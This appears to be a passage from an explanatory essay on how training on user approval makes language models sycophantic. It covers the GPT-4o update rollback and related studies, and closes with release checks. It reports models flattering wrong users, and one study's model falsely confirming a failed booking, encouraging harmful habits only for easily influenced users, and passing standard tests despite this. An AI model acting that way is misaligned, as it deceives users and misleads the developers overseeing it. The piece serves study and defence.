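| A/B test | The small group of users seemed to like the model | Why they liked it, and what its advice led to |
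| Expert testers | The tone had changed, and the behaviour "felt" slightly off | A clear name for the problem, or a measure of how common it was |

The expert testers came closest to finding the fault, but none of them explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' vague impression justified delaying an update with good test results. It released the model because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

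The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen from early usage and feedback that the model was not behaving as expected. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### How strongly people reward flattery

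*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that raters favoured answers that matched the user's views, but also favoured truthful ones. The study used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's comparisons by 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive each answer was, and then measured how well each feature predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

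A model should agree with a user who is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, also recorded whether the user's claim was valid. They used a language model to grade comparisons from three datasets. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes by users of Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from people in five countries. In all three, the preferred and rejected answers were most often equally agreeable.

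Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, however, the difference was 23.4 points among Arena's users, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. This suggests that people using a chatbot for their own purposes may reward unjustified agreement more than paid raters do. The datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, so the type of judge may not fully explain the gap.

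A slight preference can have a large effect in training. Suppose people choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model then scores it 0.2 higher. With a weak KL penalty, that small lead can make the policy give the higher-scoring answer almost every time, as with the five versions of the moon story. In practice, other rewards may counteract this, so it matters if they lose influence.

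AI judges can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading rubrics for qualities such as supportiveness, and some of the rubrics rewarded answers for validating the user's views. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B on 20 rubrics that emphasised such a quality and on 20 that favoured its opposite. The models trained to emphasise the quality agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often after 10 training steps and 3 points more often after 1,000. The researchers chose these qualities because they were likely to produce this effect, so the experiment shows that the problem can occur but does not measure how common it is.

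In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how flattery affects the people who receive it. They first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They also gave the models posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

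They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. Those who received endorsement became 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, participants rated the endorsing answers 9–15% higher in quality. In the experiments that measured trust, they also trusted the endorsing model more and were 13% more willing to use it again.

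A rating collected after such a conversation would therefore reward the model that made people less willing to apologise. The experiments had no neutral version, so the disapproving model may have caused part of the difference. In the real conflicts, nobody established who was at fault, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The other two experiments used situations in which other people had judged the person to be in the wrong, and willingness to repair the relationship fell by more in these, by 21% and 28%.

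### Learning which users to mislead

Training on user approval can produce worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B with KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model had to book a ticket, but the booking tool always returned an error. The simulated users couldn't see the error and tended to react badly when the model mentioned it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

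In another task, users described harmful habits such as substance abuse. Most rewarded good advice, but 2% were easily influenced and rewarded the model for encouraging the habit. The model learned to encourage only those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

Suppose 2 users in 100 give +1 for encouragement and −1 for good advice, while the other 98 do the opposite. Giving everyone good advice earns an average reward of 0.96. Encouraging those 2 and giving the other 98 good advice earns 1.00, so training pushes the policy to tell the two groups apart. A developer who looked only at average ratings would see a slight improvement.

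Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect the problem. When 2% of users were easily influenced, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful advice. A filter that removed harmful conversations stopped the false booking confirmations, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking.

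Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually has no information about them. It can still exploit weaknesses that many raters share, but it can't adapt its answer to one person. Live chat is an exception, since raters reveal something about themselves as they write.

Williams and colleagues programmed the simulated users to give this kind of feedback, so the experiments don't show how many real users would do the same. The models tested are also old and small. Even so, the results show that a developer can't dismiss a harmful preference just because few users have it.

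### What real users reveal

Cursor's developers argue for keeping users in training despite these failures, rather than relying on simulations and tests, because real users complain when a model cheats. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward accurately captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition.

The GPT-4o update partly supports them. Within two days, real use exposed a fault that automatic tests and a small trial had not made clear. User feedback was one of the signals OpenAI looked at that weekend, so the same kind of information may have both contributed to the problem and helped reveal it. This time, people interpreted the feedback instead of letting it directly change the model.

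But the argument depends on whether users notice a fault and dislike it. A programmer soon notices broken code and has a reason to complain. Someone with a false booking confirmation may not find out until they reach the airport, long after giving a thumbs-up. Someone who enjoys being told they were right in an argument may never complain. Even programmers' reactions don't reveal every fault, as Composer's needless questions showed.

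### Checks for a release

A release procedure therefore needs evidence that doesn't come from the ratings used in training. A developer can start by having held-out raters, whose judgements played no part in training, compare the new model with the current one without knowing which is which. About 800 comparisons are enough to reliably detect a 55% preference for one version. These raters would probably have caught the repeated farewells, and they could detect the kind of decline that Gao and colleagues measured. They should judge other people's conversations, because they are less likely to reward an answer that flatters someone else.

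Separate reward models can check far more answers than raters can. They should be trained on different people's judgements, since models trained on the same labels tend to make the same mistakes. Scores from Meta's helpfulness model did fall when training put more weight on hearts. Varying the prompts also helps, as the warning sign for version 12 of Meta's character model came from a second set of prompts. Neither measure would reliably have caught GPT-4o's flattery if the people who provided all the labels liked being flattered.

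Tests for sycophancy work best when only the user's view changes. Sharma and colleagues, for example, asked models to comment on the same poem, with the user claiming either to have written it or not to have written it. Such tests should also include users who are right, because otherwise a model that always disagreed would pass. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models should also be tested with memory, because putting a matching description of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. Tests like these would probably have caught the GPT-4o update. To find harm aimed at a few users, as in Williams and colleagues' experiments, developers also have to inspect answers to prompts like those used in training and report results separately for different kinds of users.

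Long-term measures can catch faults that users discover only later. The developer could check whether a booking exists the next day, or ask a sample of users a week later whether the advice helped. The first check would have exposed the false bookings, and the second might have shown how flattery affected people's relationships. Counting how many users come back is not enough, because Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the model that endorsed them. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as retention are hard to predict from individual answers, so these checks will slow down a release.

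Expert testers noticed something wrong with the April update to GPT-4o but couldn't stop its release. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases when qualitative evidence points to behaviour problems, even if A/B tests look good. This policy could have stopped the April update. It will also sometimes delay a good model over a false alarm, so testers should say what worries them, and the developer should then look for more evidence.

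Rollback limits how long a fault can do harm, but it doesn't detect the fault. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o because it still had it, yet users had the faulty version for several days. Fewer people would be exposed if the developer released an update to a small share of users first and kept the old version ready to replace it. The developer should also decide in advance which signs will trigger a rollback and who can order it, so that good ratings don't delay the decision.
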